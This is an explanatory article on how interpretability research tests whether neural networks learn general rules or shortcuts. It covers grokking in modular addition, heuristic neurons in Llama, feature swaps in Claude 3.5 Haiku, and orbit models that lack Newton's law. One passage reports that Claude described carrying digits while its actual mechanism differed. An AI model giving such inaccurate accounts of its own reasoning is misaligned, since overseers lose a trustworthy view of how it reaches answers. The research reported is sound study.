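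To test whether a model uses a rule or a shortcut, researchers change its activations while it runs. They can remove one part's contribution (ablation) or replace it with the activations from a different question. If the answer changes in the way a proposed mechanism predicts, this supports the proposal. Barez and colleagues warn that changing a behavior is much weaker evidence than identifying its mechanism. For example, cutting the power to a calculator changes its answers without showing how it adds.

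### A network that learned to add on a clock

The clearest case of a learned rule comes from clock-style arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around after 112, so that 112 + 1 = 0. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

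An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how the network's method works. To add 8 and 7:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The cosine and sine of an angle give its position on the circle, which is (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7.
2. Combine the positions with the school formulas for adding angles. The new cosine is $(-0.5)(-0.87) - (-0.87)(-0.5) = 0$, and the new sine is $(-0.87)(-0.87) + (-0.5)(-0.5) \approx 1$. That position is 90°, or 3 o'clock.
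3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this position. The score is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else.
4. Repeat with a different angle per hour, such as 150°, and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 30° per hour | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Score with 150° per hour | 0.50 | −0.87 | 1.00 | −0.87 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
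| Total | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

With one angle, the right answer beats its neighbors by only 0.13. With two, it leads every other answer by at least 1. The real network used five angles. For numbers $a$ and $b$, its score for a possible answer $c$ was approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

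Ablation confirmed that the network relied on this method. Removing any of the five components made its answers worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. A network that looked up memorized answers would not need five particular angles.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could track it through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized answers and did not use the five components. From then until about pass 9,400, it used them more and more, even for questions it had already memorized, but still did badly on new questions. Its accuracy on new questions jumped only afterwards, as it lost the memorized answers. Training penalized large parameters, which favored the general method because it needed smaller ones than the memorized answers did. Someone who tested the network at pass 8,000 would have concluded that it had only memorized, although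 it had already learned most of the general method.

Researchers can also miss a rule because they analyze the network the wrong way. Networks that learned to multiply numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, seemed to have no tidy method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabeled the numbers. If numbers wrap around at 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 6 is $3^3$ and 4 is $3^4$, multiplying them means adding the exponents. The exponents wrap around at 6, so 3 + 4 gives 1, and the answer is $3^1 = 3$. Labeling each number by its exponent showed that the networks were adding these exponents on a clock.

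Finding a rule in one network doesn't show that another network with the same score uses it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task.

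### Arithmetic from many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, do the arithmetic they learned from ordinary text. To find which parts of the model calculate 226 − 68, for example, they ran it on another problem, 21 + 17, and saved its activations. They then ran it on 226 − 68 with one part's activations replaced by the saved ones, and measured how far the model's preference moved from the correct answer, 158, toward 38, the answer to the other problem. After repeating this for every part and many problems, they identified a small set of parts that accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

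Within these parts, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to do most of the arithmetic. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's activations. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% followed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

Several patterns together can give an answer that no single pattern gives. Suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results from 130 to 160, and a third supports results that end in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, while accuracy on other problems fell less.

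Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorized answers. The bag is far more compact than a table of answers. About 500,000 additions have a result of 1,000 or less, so 3,200 neurons are too few for one per sum. The heuristics sometimes fail, though. Problems the model got wrong matched more of the patterns than problems it got right, but the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

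The researchers chose the pattern categories themselves and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped with a category by more than 60%. The models read each number up to 1,000 as a single token. The method taught in schools works on separate digits, so models that read one digit at a time may calculate differently. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out the carrying.

### One mechanism in several contexts

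Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, also combines partial results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, units that are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They used the copy to form hypotheses about how the model reaches an answer, then tested them by changing activations in the original model.

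When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group computes the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together they give 95. But Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, so a model's account of its method is poor evidence of the method it used.

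The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Another example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A memorized citation would not explain why changing an addition feature changes the year in this way.

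Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of swap on a geography question. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answers Austin. It could have memorized the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step affects the answer. They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so a correct answer can come from both routes at once.

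Claude and Llama add numbers by similar mechanisms, both combining a rough range with information about digits. Nikankin and colleagues emphasize that the rules are partial, while Lindsey and colleagues emphasize how widely Claude reuses them. Both descriptions could be true of the same model.

Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This is relevant to why larger models do better on so many tests at once. If they only stored more patterns, we would have no reason to expect the shared proportion to grow. However, a comparison of two models is limited evidence.

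### Removing the parts that few tasks use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorized from general ability across a whole model. They estimated how much each component of the parameters affects a model's predictions, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. Components that many texts use have a large average effect, while those that only help recite a single passage have almost none. They removed the components with the smallest average effects from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and tested it again.

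| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning therefore seems to rely on components that the model uses for many kinds of text. Mathematics suffered more than factual recall, which is more surprising. In one school problem, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

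This fits the finding that arithmetic depends on many specialized neurons, but it doesn't mean the model memorized its sums. Merullo and colleagues point out that precise calculation might need narrowly used components even if the model hasn't memorized any individual sum. Arithmetic may also be easier to damage because a small error makes the whole answer wrong.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

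A model can predict a system accurately without learning the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Kepler similarly predicted orbits well by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems.

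Instead of reading the network's activations, Vafa and colleagues studied how it learned new tasks:

1. They chose the facts that matter in Newton's theory, which are the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these make up the state of a solar system.
2. They made 100 small sets of training examples. In each, the correct output was a different simple function of the state.
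3. They trained a separate copy of the network on each set and recorded its predictions for other orbits.
4. They checked whether the copies made similar predictions for orbits in similar states and different predictions for orbits in different states.
5. They compared the results with those of a simple program that received the true state.

Many functions can fit the same few examples, so a network's predictions for other inputs show which properties of those inputs it relies on. This network often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

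Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same search found the correct law every time from the predictions of the program with the true state.

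That program had an easier task than the network, which could not work out a planet's mass from its positions because the mass barely affects the orbit. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct force values for each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits reveal both masses, and that network also failed.

In a small experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did mostly poorly, although their training data certainly covered Newton's law. They received a planet's positions and ten force values without being told that the values were forces. They may have learned the law but failed to recognize that it applied, like Gick and Holyoak's students without the hint.

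*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original network's failure partly to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated label, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used the coordinates themselves and added noise during training. Their networks then learned one of two methods, depending on how many past positions they could use.

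When the network was given 100 of a planet's positions, a probe could read the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly from the activations, but the force only roughly. When it was given two positions, the probe could read the force almost perfectly. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not its whole orbit, so the network has to work out how gravity changes the velocity. A general-purpose network can therefore learn something like Newton's force-based method if its design prevents it from fitting an ellipse instead.

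The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that calculated forces, because noise affected it less. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. Still, a probe shows only that the force is present in the second network's activations. Running Vafa and colleagues' test on that network would show whether it can use the force for new tasks.

### From a mechanism to a claim about ability

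A collection of heuristics can be broad enough to count as mastery of a rule. Schoolchildren also memorize the sums of single digits, and chess masters play well partly by recalling patterns of pieces. If a model's heuristics give the right answer for every pair of two-digit numbers, it can add two-digit numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that models have a hierarchy of mechanisms, some shallow and some sophisticated enough to count as understanding.

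Knowing how a model gets its answers is most useful for predicting where it will fail. A feature that links 6 and 8 to answers ending in 4 gives the wrong last digit in base nine, where 6 + 8 is written 15. A model that adds correctly in base nine must override such features, or add in base ten and convert the result. Evaluators could find out which it does by changing the features while the model runs, and then write questions that its method should get wrong.

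A model may also have a mechanism and not use it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers edited a new fact into a model. The model could recall the fact but failed to use it in multi-step questions. Similarly, Claude's use of its addition features in journal citations doesn't guarantee that it uses them wherever a text calls for addition.

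Failing to find a shared mechanism is weaker evidence than finding one. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their method can also split one mechanism into several features, so a model may reuse its mechanisms more than the analysis shows.

Applying these methods to the strongest current models is harder. Lindsey and colleagues trace how a model chooses a single token, but a model that reasons at length may write thousands before it answers. Outside evaluators often can't see a commercial model's activations, so they would have to rely on the developer to run the analysis or give them access.
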